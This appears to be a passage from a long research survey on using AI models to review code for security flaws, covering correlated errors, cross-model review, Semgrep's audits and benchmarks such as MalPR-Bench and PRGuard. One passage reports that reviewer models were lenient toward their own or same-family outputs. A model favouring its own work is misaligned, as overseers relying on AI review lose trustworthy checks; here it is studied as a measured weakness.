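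Suppose a model leaves a flaw in 10 of 100 changes, and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws in general. If the reviewer misses this model's flaws at the same rate, 2 flawed changes get through. If it misses 60% of the kinds of flaw this model tends to introduce, 6 get through. This invented example shows why a reviewer's average performance on other people's code can be misleading.

Two studies have measured how often different programs fail in the same way. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on unusual inputs, such as the largest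 permitted value.

They also let several programs vote on each output, which corrects a mistake only if most of the programs avoid it. With five programs from different models, voting raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

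*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program, which decides whether to authorize a missile launch against incoming threats. This time, coding agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages, using models from several companies. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

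Changing the model can't remove this source of shared error. Human programmers also failed on the same inputs in 1986. If a request doesn't say who may open an invoice, another company's model lacks that information too, although an explicit instruction to look for vulnerabilities may lead it to flag the omission.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. A second opinion is less useful when some errors are shared, but it still helps.

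The evidence is mixed on whether better models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to Song, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

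Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' code failed in more distinctive ways, while weaker models tended to share generic mistakes. The type of task may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in many ways. Most of their 12 models were small or old by late 2026, so it is unclear whether the leading models' code still fails in such distinctive ways.

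### Whether a different model reviews better

Outside programming, there is good evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured each reviewer's gain, which is how much more often the answers it accepted were right than answers overall. If 60% of all answers are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

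Gains from review were largest when the reviewer came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-review may add little partly because some models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

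Song's October experiment also measured how much different models' findings overlap. Pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the planted errors that either review had found. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, and Claude and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37%. Low overlap isn't necessarily useful, since a poor reviewer also lowers the overlap by finding fewer errors.

A different model also raised its own false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms by GPT and Gemini reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A security reviewer could make the same mistake about a protective function newer than its training data.

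The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so the results may reflect skill more than how well two different models work together. Some repairs were also trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program.

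Among the reviews the researchers examined, the harmful ones often replaced a sound approach with a new one, while the helpful ones tended to repair a single fault. The researchers suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the code needs any change before rewriting it.

BOBA gives weaker support for review by another model. The GPT reviewers rejected more wrong code from other models than from themselves, but they also rejected about half of the correct code. They were strict even with other GPT models, so they were lenient only with their own code. A company that switched from self-review to one of these reviewers would block more bad changes but also many more good ones. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents need an outside check, such as a test or a person who runs the program. When told only that their work had failed, the agents fixed a third to a half of their mistakes in one round.

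In a much smaller test, *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) found no benefit from review by another company's model. That model reviewed patches for 12 GitHub issues, and the original model then decided what to change. In the 40 runs that finished, no patch went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, or from passing to failing. Twelve issues are too few to rule out a useful effect, and the hidden tests would not detect the repair of a security flaw they didn't cover.

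*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can replace most human review, but warns that models from one family may overlook the same vulnerabilities when writing and reviewing. It proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly using different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. This should let fewer flaws through, but a false alarm from any one reviewer would hold up a sound change. If the reviewers were as strict as the GPT models in BOBA, the first reviewer alone would hold up about half of the correct code.

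## Semgrep's 2025 and 2026 tests: false alarms and missed flaws

False alarms were also the main problem in September 2025, when Semgrep had two coding agents audit 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, both now well out of date.

Each agent searched every application once for each of six types of flaw. Semgrep's researchers then checked all 445 reports by hand and tested most of them on a running application.

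| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real reports | Codex: real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Login bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

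Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. Server-side request forgery makes the server send requests to addresses it should not contact.

About 20 of the real flaws were highly severe, so the audits had some value. But Claude Code raised six false alarms for every real flaw. Some were harmless, such as advice to rewrite a database query that was already safe. Others came with a "fix" that broke working pages by cleaning the same text twice.

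The prompt probably made this worse. It told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find them all. If an application had none, the agent had to contradict the user to be right. Shahriar and colleagues found that telling a later Claude model that code was vulnerable made it flag far more harmless functions, so the agent might have done better than 14% with a neutral prompt.

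### Why ownership checks were easier

To report SQL injection correctly, an agent has to follow a user's input from the web request through several functions to the database command. It also has to identify any function along the way that makes the input safe, or safe code will look vulnerable. A missing ownership check, by contrast, can be visible in the few lines that fetch a record.

In *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), Semgrep sorted Claude Code's 59 ownership reports by where the application checked access.

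| Where the application checked access | Real reports |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 |
| Across several files | 0 of 19 |
| Automatically, in the framework or similar code | 0 of 18 |

(The real reports add up to 14, one more than Semgrep's total.)

One of the real flaws was in a single function in Indico, a program for organizing events. The function was supposed to check whether the current user could view another user's account. But it first replaced the current user with the requested one, so it checked whether that user could edit their own account, which was always allowed.

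In a typical false alarm, Claude Code flagged a function that took a project number from the request and passed it to a second function in another file. The second function checked that the user owned the project, but Claude Code judged the first without considering the second.

The evidence that ownership flaws are easy to find is weaker than it looks in the table. Ten of Claude Code's 13 real findings came from one application, where every report was right. In the other applications, only 3 of 49 reports were real, about the same rate as for SQL injection. Codex also did badly with a newer model, GPT-5-Codex. Only 2 of its 44 reports were real, including 1 of the 25 about code with all its checks in one function or file.

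### The same prompt, run again

Semgrep also ran the ownership prompt three times on each of three applications. On one, the first run gave 3 findings, the second 6 and the third 11, with only partial overlap. Semgrep doesn't say how many of these findings were real, so the third run was not necessarily the best. On another application, only the first run reported a missing permission check on a search page.

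Semgrep blames the amount of code the agent has to read. It says the agent loses track of earlier details as it reads, and that the agent's harness summarizes the conversation to shorten it, which can drop function names and file paths. This explanation is plausible, but Semgrep didn't test it. The agent could also end up in a different part of the program because it happened to open a different file first.

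Such variation causes trouble for companies that track flaws automatically. Many tracking systems treat a flaw as fixed if it doesn't appear in the next scan, but the model may have missed it.

Repeating the audit helps if the misses are random. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a model found three of four known flaws in website plugins, with a detection rate of up to 63%. If runs were independent, at least one of three would find a flaw with a 63% detection rate about 95% of the time.

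Newer models can report consistent results and still miss most flaws. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) ran five models five times each on its most difficult codebase, which had 27 known ownership flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reported nearly the same flaws every time, but each found only 4 of the 27 across its five runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less consistent and found between 5 and 7 each. All five models together found 8.

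About half of the 19 flaws that every model missed involved checks spread across a long path through the code. The rest were simple but less familiar. For example, the models noticed missing ownership checks on file downloads, the usual textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake in code that handled documents and prompts.

### The June 2026 test

In June 2026, Semgrep tested newer models on code whose flaws its researchers had already identified, so this time it could measure recall. A post ten days later gives the same score for Semgrep's own tool on missing ownership checks alone, so the flaws in the June test were apparently all of that type.

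| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Model cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, guided prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | 21.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, guided prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | 16.3% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | 20.4% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | 53.5% | $0.62 |

The guided prompt described the flaw, listed common patterns and things to skip, and suggested how to search. Claude Security is Anthropic's harness for finding vulnerabilities, and Semgrep Multimodal is the product Semgrep sells.

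The rounded percentages fit a list of 115 to 119 known flaws, of which Opus 4.8 found 15, GPT-5.5 found 11, Claude Security found 14 and Semgrep Multimodal found 50. If these reconstructed counts are right, the first three set-ups differed by at most four flaws, which is too few to rank them, but Semgrep Multimodal's lead is much too large to be luck.

Measured recall is only as reliable as the list of known flaws. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), people reviewed 275 places in four codebases and judged 144 of them to be real ownership flaws. The other 131 show whether a model raises false alarms on code that someone has checked.

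Semgrep doesn't explain in its posts how it chose those 275 places. If they came from scanner results, the list leaves out every flaw the scanners missed, and true recall is lower than reported. If many of them came from Semgrep's own tool, the list also favours that tool.

The list of flaws also seems to have varied between tests. In August, a run of Opus 4.8 cost $17.61. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) gives the cost per real finding as $1.04, which works out to 17 real findings. At the published recall of 14.3%, the list had about 119 flaws, not 144.

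### What the harness adds

Semgrep says its tool has higher recall because it compensates for the models' difficulty in identifying where to look. When the models searched on their own, they missed up to 90% of the endpoints, which are the places where requests enter an application, such as the address of an invoice page.

Semgrep Multimodal uses static analysis to find the code that the model should review. Semgrep's *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026) describes a program that first lists the places that matter for security. For each place, the program collects the relevant functions and the path the data takes, and the model reviews only that extract. In the online shop, the program would list the invoice page, the PDF download and every other way to reach an invoice, and the model would review each in turn.

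In June, the harness multiplied recall by 3.5 with the same model, at about the same precision. The later results below, from Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (July 2026), are less clear-cut.

| Model | Guided prompt: precision / recall | Semgrep Multimodal: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% / 21% | 73% / 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% / 14% | 73% / 36% |
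| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% / 25% | 53% / 73% |

Here the harness raised Opus 4.8's recall only 1.5 times, and every model became less precise. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall nearly tripled, but almost half of its reports were false.

The factor also depends on the prompt. It was seven or eight in earlier tests and fell to 3.5 after Semgrep rewrote the guided prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. Semgrep deserves credit for improving the results of the models it competes with, but another rewrite might lower the factor again.

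Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, and one result supports this. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses. But a better model can also have a large effect. With only a guided prompt, Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 58.8% in Semgrep's post of 14 August and 38.2% in its post of 25 August. Even the lower figure is 2.7 times Opus 4.8's. The 20-point difference between the two posts is unexplained, which is a reason not to rely on any single score.

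A security harness doesn't always help, and in June Claude Security did no better than a prompt. In August, Semgrep (2026) reported 80.1% precision and 13.9% recall for Claude Security with Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, compared with 57.5% precision and 59.9% recall for Semgrep Multimodal. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Claude Security looks for many types of flaw and Semgrep counted only one.

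The same objection applies to Claude Security's $72.55 per real finding, since some of that money paid for a search for other flaws. In the other set-ups, the price of the model is also a small part of the total cost once checking is included. If checking each report costs $50, the figure Haynes used for reviewing a change, a real finding costs about $71 with the guided prompt, $73 with Semgrep Multimodal and $151 with Claude Security. A hundredfold difference in model price thus becomes a twofold difference in total cost. In the 2025 audit, Claude Code's real findings cost about $2.50 each in model fees but would have cost about $360 each with checking included.

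### From 14% to 71% precision

Measured precision rose fivefold in nine months, but the two tests are not directly comparable. The 2025 test covered six types of flaw, and its prompt stated firmly that the flaws existed. The 2026 prompt covered one type and included instructions on what to ignore. The tests also used different applications, and in 2025 the precision of Claude Code's ownership reports ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the application. Recall can't be compared because there is no earlier figure.

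The models probably became more precise. In Semgrep's guided-prompt tests from June to August 2026, precision was between 68% and 91% for nearly every model, far above anything in the 2025 table. Recall was below 30% for most of them. A flaw reported by such an audit is usually worth checking, but an empty report is weak evidence that the code has no flaws, because a model with 12.6% recall would be expected to find only one or two of ten ownership flaws.

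### Decoys and repaired code

The high precision may not carry over to other kinds of flaw. *SBVUL* (2026), an academic study, used 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. One agent picked out suspicious lines, and a second confirmed them or ruled them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still confirmed a flaw in 54% of the repaired functions. Its precision on individual lines was 31.5% and its recall was 60.5%.

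Semgrep had run a similar test in its July audit, and every model stopped reporting a flaw once Semgrep added the missing check. But that test used only flaws the models had already found, mostly simple ones in file-handling code. The repaired functions in *SBVUL* were a harder test because they included flaws the model might never have correctly identified.

Fluid Attacks, which also sells a scanner, ran a test with 100 real flaws and 100 decoys. Moya reports in *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark* that Claude Code found 8 of the real flaws and flagged no decoys, while Codex found 9 and flagged 2. The company's own harness, using Opus 4.8, found 47 real flaws but flagged 30 decoys. This supports Semgrep's finding that a harness can raise recall and its July finding that false alarms rise too.

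Fluid Attacks recommends its harness with a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. This combination had the highest F1, even though it barely distinguished real flaws from decoys. It found 72 real flaws but also flagged 66 of the 100 decoys. Its precision was 52%, and a tool that flagged everything would have had 50%.

Recall also depends heavily on the list of flaws used. Hasan's *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* reports recall of 52% for Opus 4.8 working as an agent and 19% for Semgrep's scanner. The product of Hasan's own company had the highest recall, at 95%. Chaddha and Cao's *Inside the benchmark* reports a ProjectDiscovery test in which Claude found 41 of 74 flaws in three applications written by AI, with 24 false alarms. The list contains only flaws that at least one of the tested scanners found, so 55% is an upper limit on Claude's recall.

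### The harness effect in academic tests

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent check on the value of a security harness. The study used 265 real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which had introduced a known vulnerability. Each reviewer received the diff and the repository, and a finding counted only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models.

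OpenAI's Codex Security harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it returned no findings for some changes, and cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. Neither harness came close to the threefold gain Semgrep measured.

A likely reason is that a diff already points reviewers to the relevant code, which is much of what Semgrep's harness does. The diff almost always included the file with the flaw, so the reviewers rarely had trouble finding the right place. In 68% of their misses, they reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but gave the wrong cause, and listing endpoints wouldn't help with that. Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision, so their test doesn't show how many false alarms these reviewers would raise on ordinary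 changes.

Even in whole repositories, the best harness can depend on the model. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a description of a known vulnerability and asked them to locate it. On the 31 hardest cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in seven (22.6%) with the OpenHands harness and three (9.7%) with Claude Code. GLM-5.2 succeeded in two (6.5%) with OpenHands and four (12.9%) with Claude Code. These counts are so small that they are weak evidence for choosing either harness.

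## MalPR-Bench: blocking a change for the right reason

A reviewer can block a vulnerable change but misdiagnose the flaw, and a test that only counts blocked changes will record this as a success. But the developer may then fix the wrong thing, resubmit the change and get it approved with the real flaw still in it. Chen and colleagues built MalPR-Bench in August 2026 to measure how often reviewers block a vulnerable pull request for the wrong reason.

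MalPR-Bench has 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 corrected controls from 44 repositories. The flaws come from ordinary projects, but Chen and colleagues call the vulnerable pull requests malicious because they assume, as a worst case, that whoever submitted them wants to get a flaw past the reviewer. The reviewer therefore has to treat the title, description, comments and tests as claims to check.

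| Group | How the researchers obtained the cases | Vulnerable | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Security fixes that later proved incomplete, used only to build the researchers' own reviewer | 14 | 0 |
| Incomplete fixes | The same method, applied to other projects | 19 | 6 |
| Omitted checks | Real fixes with one security check left out | 7 | 7 |
| Removed checks | Real fixes reversed, so that the change deletes a check | 37 | 37 |
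| Production flaws | Previously unknown flaws in live projects | 12 | 0 |

The 44 cases with omitted or removed checks are artificial changes based on security advisories from 2025. Yang and colleagues, who tested reviewers on the original commits that introduced vulnerabilities, object that when a case is built from a later fix, the diff centres on the code that needed repair. A real change may contain many other things that distract the reviewer.

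### Verdict, identification and evidence

Before grading any reviews, the researchers wrote down which flaw a reviewer should find in each vulnerable pull request, which descriptions they would accept and which facts the review had to establish. Each review then gets three scores of 0 or 1:

- **V (verdict)** is 1 if the reviewer blocks the change.
- **I (identification)** is 1 if the review describes the affected behaviour, the missing or broken security condition and the consequence. "Authorization issue" is too vague to count.
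- **E (evidence)** is 1 if the review identifies the flaw and also supports it with correct facts and code locations from the repository.

A block is attributable, meaning the reviewer made it for the right reason, only if all three scores are 1. In symbols, A = V ∧ I ∧ E, where ∧ means "and".

The automation platform, for example, let users resume a saved run from another project. To score on identification, a review must state that the user supplies a run identifier, that the identifier reaches a lookup not limited to the current project, and that users can therefore reach other projects' runs. To score on evidence, it must also cite the code that accepts the identifier, the unrestricted lookup, and something in the repository showing that the lookup should be restricted.

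CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked this change because of a problem with how the program displayed secrets on the user's side. It therefore scored V = 1, I = 0 and E = 0, and the block was not attributable. Fixing the display would have left the other projects' conversations exposed.

Each case has one target, so a reviewer that finds a different real flaw earns nothing for it. Two models graded identification and evidence without knowing which system had written the review. Two people then settled the models' disagreements and spot-checked their agreements. The two people worked together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

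### How PRGuard checks its own suspicions

Chen and colleagues also built PRGuard, a reviewer that proposes a flaw in one step and tries to confirm it in another. It works from the pull request and a frozen copy of the repository, not from any conversation in which the code was written.

1. A fixed program collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar functions that already have a security check. It does this before any model runs, so a model's first guess can't determine what the later steps see.
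2. A model describes what the change does, including where data comes from, what protects it and where it ends up. It marks anything it can't establish as unknown and doesn't propose a flaw yet.
3. PRGuard gathers more leads in two ways. A small knowledge base of 21 flaw mechanisms, drawn from the development cases, suggests connections to follow. A separate list of places to examine comes from the changed code itself, so a poor match in the knowledge base can't end the search.
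4. The model states one or more candidate flaws, with the conditions that would make each one exploitable and any gaps in the proof.
5. A separate model call checks those conditions against the repository and confirms, downgrades or rejects each candidate. It can ask for a missing definition but can't search freely or propose a new flaw.
6. A fixed rule sets the verdict. A confirmed flaw blocks the change, a downgraded one produces a comment, and otherwise PRGuard approves. A last model call writes the review but can't alter the verdict.

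On the invoice page, the candidate would be the missing ownership check. In the checking step, PRGuard would determine whether the customer controls the invoice number and whether the database function already restricts the lookup. If the function does, PRGuard should reject the candidate.

The design is sensible, but the checking step still receives the earlier step's description of the flaw, and Shahriar and colleagues found that an earlier verdict can influence a model's output. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two steps with a single combined step under otherwise identical conditions, so the benefit of separating them is unknown.

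### Similar blocks, different diagnoses

CodeRabbit's rate limits and cost restricted the comparison to 31 vulnerable cases: the 19 incomplete fixes and the 12 production flaws. PRGuard used the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro. For CodeRabbit, the researchers counted any actionable security finding marked critical or major as a block. The figures for the 19 incomplete fixes are the totals minus the production results.

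| Cases | Reviewer | Blocked | Identified | With evidence | Attributable blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 incomplete fixes | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 production flaws | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All 31 | PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| | CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

PRGuard blocked two fewer changes than CodeRabbit but identified 1.38 times as many target flaws. The difference was largest in the 14 cases where the flaw was a missing check. Each reviewer blocked 9 of these, but PRGuard identified the flaw in 9 and CodeRabbit in 3.

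However, PRGuard's whole lead comes from the 12 production flaws, which it had found itself. On the other 19 cases, the two reviewers identified the same number of flaws, and CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks.

The threefold lead on missing checks has the same cause. Nine of the 14 missing-check cases are production flaws, and only three production flaws are of another kind. PRGuard identified ten production flaws, so at least seven of its nine successes on missing checks were production flaws. Neither reviewer can have identified more than two of the other five missing-check cases, which did not come from PRGuard's own discoveries.

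PRGuard made the discoveries with GPT-5.5 and used DeepSeek for the comparison, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The same program collects the evidence in both cases, so a flaw that PRGuard tends to miss was unlikely to enter the group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can't establish which reviewer is better in general.

The production cases are much better evidence that a reviewer can block a change without identifying the actual flaw. CodeRabbit raised an alarm on ten real flaws, but in six cases it recommended fixing something else. Across all 31 cases, a third of its blocks were for the wrong reason.

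Other studies have found gaps of a similar size. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mostly older models on functions supplied with related code and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and described the faulty one as good practice.

A correct diagnosis can also appear far down the model's list of findings. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.6 had the highest recall, at 78.1%, but its first finding described the real flaw in only 46% to 56% of the changes. A developer who fixed only the first problem would often leave the vulnerability in place.

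### False alarms and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard alone on the omitted and removed checks, using both models. In each cell below, the first number is for GPT-5.5 and the second for DeepSeek.

| Vulnerable cases | Blocked | Identified | Attributable blocks | Controls wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 incomplete fixes | 13 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 12 / 9 | 0 / 0 of 6 |
| 7 omitted checks | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 of 7 |
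| 37 removed checks | 26 / 33 | 37 / 37 | 26 / 33 | 3 / 3 of 37 |

With GPT-5.5, PRGuard described all 37 removed checks correctly but blocked only 26 of the changes. This is the opposite of CodeRabbit's failure, and probably less serious when a person reads the comments. But if an automatic rule merges every change that isn't blocked, the other 11 flaws get through.

PRGuard wrongly blocked 5 of the 50 controls with GPT-5.5 (10%) and 4 with DeepSeek (8%). The rate on ordinary changes could be quite different, because every control is a security fix and may look more suspicious than a typical change. A control can also contain an unrelated real flaw that might justify blocking it.

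The results don't show whether CodeRabbit raises fewer false alarms. It reviewed only the six controls for the incomplete fixes and blocked none of them, and PRGuard didn't block any of the six either. With so few cases, zero blocks is compatible with a false-alarm rate above 30%.

The search for production flaws gives another rough measure of PRGuard's reliability. The researchers started with about 890 historical changes and used a model to pick about 80 that seemed worth a full review. PRGuard blocked 19 of those. The researchers confirmed 14 of the flaws in the source code and reproduced 12. So about three-quarters of the blocks were sound, though only among changes the model had already picked as worth reviewing.

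A second run of PRGuard on the 44 omitted and removed checks reversed 11 of DeepSeek's verdicts and 8 of GPT-5.5's. The diagnosis changed less often, in 3 cases for DeepSeek and 2 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's count of flaws with sufficient evidence fell from 36 to 29, matching GPT-5.5, which had 29 in both runs. The difference between the two models in the table may therefore be partly due to chance.

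### How much a fresh reviewer needs to read

A reviewer can prove any of these flaws without seeing the conversation behind the change, but it may need code that the author didn't change. Chen and colleagues recorded where the necessary evidence was. In 20 of the 31 cases in the CodeRabbit comparison, the changed lines were enough. Four cases needed unchanged code in the same files, and seven needed code in other files. CodeRabbit identified 16 of the 24 flaws that could be proved from the changed files alone and none of the seven that needed other files.

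General code review has a somewhat similar pattern. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), engineers judged how much code a reviewer would need to make each of 1,505 valid comments. The diff was enough for 754, while 518 needed the whole file and 233 needed the wider repository.

To test how the amount of material affects the results, Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard on the 19 incomplete fixes with four different amounts. The first number in each cell is again for GPT-5.5 and the second for DeepSeek.

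| What PRGuard could use | Blocked | Identified | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diff alone | 9 / 10 | 13 / 10 | 6 / 6 |
| The changed files, directly connected functions and the knowledge base | 9 / 12 | 14 / 11 | 11 / 10 |
| All the collected code, without the knowledge base | 12 / 11 | 13 / 11 | 11 / 10 |
| The complete system | 13 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 12 / 10 |

The extra material helped PRGuard prove flaws much more than detect them. Most of the gain in evidence came from adding the changed files and the functions directly connected to them. The effect was stronger on the 12 cases of missing checks, which consisted of the seven omitted checks and five of the incomplete fixes. With the diff alone, PRGuard blocked one of these cases with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. The complete system blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek.

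These comparisons changed several parts of PRGuard at once, so they don't show that the extra code caused all the gains. The evidence scores suggest that something besides the extra code matters too. The researchers judged that the diff contained enough to prove 13 of the 19 flaws, but PRGuard proved only 6 from the diff.

*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best idea of how much code a reviewer needs to see. For each of 111 commits that introduced vulnerabilities, it marks the code needed to understand the flaw. The marked code totals 464 blocks, or about four blocks and 120 lines per commit, including the vulnerable code itself. GPT-5.5 named the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when given only the diff and in 75.1% when also given the marked blocks.

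That is a large gain from very little code, but an ordinary reviewer would gain less from the same amount. The annotator who approved each block knew the flaw, so the selection was itself a strong hint.

When seven models had to explore the repositories themselves, they opened 73% to 92% of the marked code on average, along with a lot of irrelevant code. They cited only 9% to 36% of the marked code in their reports. Reading more didn't reliably lead to better verdicts. Kimi K3 opened the most marked code and reached the right verdict on 56% of the commits, while GPT-5.5 opened the least and was right on 77%.

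Access to the whole repository therefore doesn't guarantee a good review. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent twice on each of seven vulnerable changes and let it search freely. It identified three of the four flaws whose evidence was in the changed files. It missed all three flaws that required a comparison with similar code elsewhere, but still blocked those changes in four of the six runs.

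Giving the reviewer preselected excerpts doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The eight models Kumar tested did worse with them, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, three excerpts chosen for their similarity to the change left Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall at 42.9%. Both tests covered general code review with models that are no longer current. But their results fit the security results, where the difficulty is choosing a small amount of relevant code.

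The task also gets harder when the code needed to explain a flaw is spread across several files. Across the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, recall fell from 69.6% when that code was in one file to 38.5% when it was in five or more. Larger changes account for some of that drop, but recall still fell among diffs of similar size.

### Why a missing check is hard to see

A reviewer can see a deleted ownership check in the diff and has to decide whether it mattered. If the author never wrote the check, the reviewer has no line to examine, and has to establish that this application needs to protect the data at that point and that nothing else already does.

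MalPR-Bench comes close to directly comparing removed checks with omitted ones. PRGuard identified all 37 removed checks with either model but only three of the seven omitted ones. Seven is a small sample, but if the two kinds were equally hard to identify, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The omitted checks may also be harder to notice because the changes look like security improvements. One such change comes from memos, a note-taking program whose developers enforced access rules in six places in a single fix. The benchmark's version leaves out the check that an attachment belongs to the user, so a reviewer has to notice one missing check in a change that otherwise tightens access.

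*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes the statement that a check is missing as a claim about the whole application. A general rule can find every lookup by invoice number, but it can't identify which ones are wrong, because that depends on who is meant to see the invoices.

Duarte and colleagues tested this on 30 published access-control flaws in web applications. An agent told to audit each application found 3. Their system used the same model but first listed every route, meaning every kind of request the application accepts. Then, one route at a time, the model worked out what the code should guarantee and tried to describe a request that would break that guarantee. This system found 19 flaws, while the static analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep found none.

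This was an audit, so much of the gain came from making the agent cover the whole application. The undirected agent used an average of 59 of its 200 available turns and usually declared itself finished. Reviewing a diff takes much less searching. But 8 of the 11 flaws the full system missed were on routes it had listed, so directing the model to the right place isn't always enough for it to find the flaw.

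A reviewer can sometimes infer what an application requires by comparing similar functions. In one production flaw in MalPR-Bench, eight functions for creating or updating data lacked an authorization check that equivalent code had. Those functions were in files the change didn't touch, and following calls from the changed code didn't lead to them. Looking for a check the functions shared didn't narrow the search either, because the program used it in 92 places. Codex blocked this change in both runs without identifying the flaw.

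A program may contain a security check that protects nothing. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found one in the code that a business-intelligence program uses to delete access tokens. Before deleting a token, the program checks whether the current user may delete tokens belonging to a given owner. But it fills in the current user as the owner instead of reading the owner from the stored token, so the check always passes. The model they used reported no flaw, and when they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

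Their system, FLINT, therefore reverses PRGuard's burden of proof. PRGuard blocks a change only after a model has confirmed the flaw. FLINT lets a model list the data that a request can reach and the checks that seem to protect it, but treats the data as unprotected until a separate program has verified a check in the code. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged an average of 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. This approach suits missing checks because it is easier for a program to verify that a check exists than to prove that none does, which would mean ruling out every place it could be.

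## AI vulnerability reports to Firefox and curl, as judged by their maintainers

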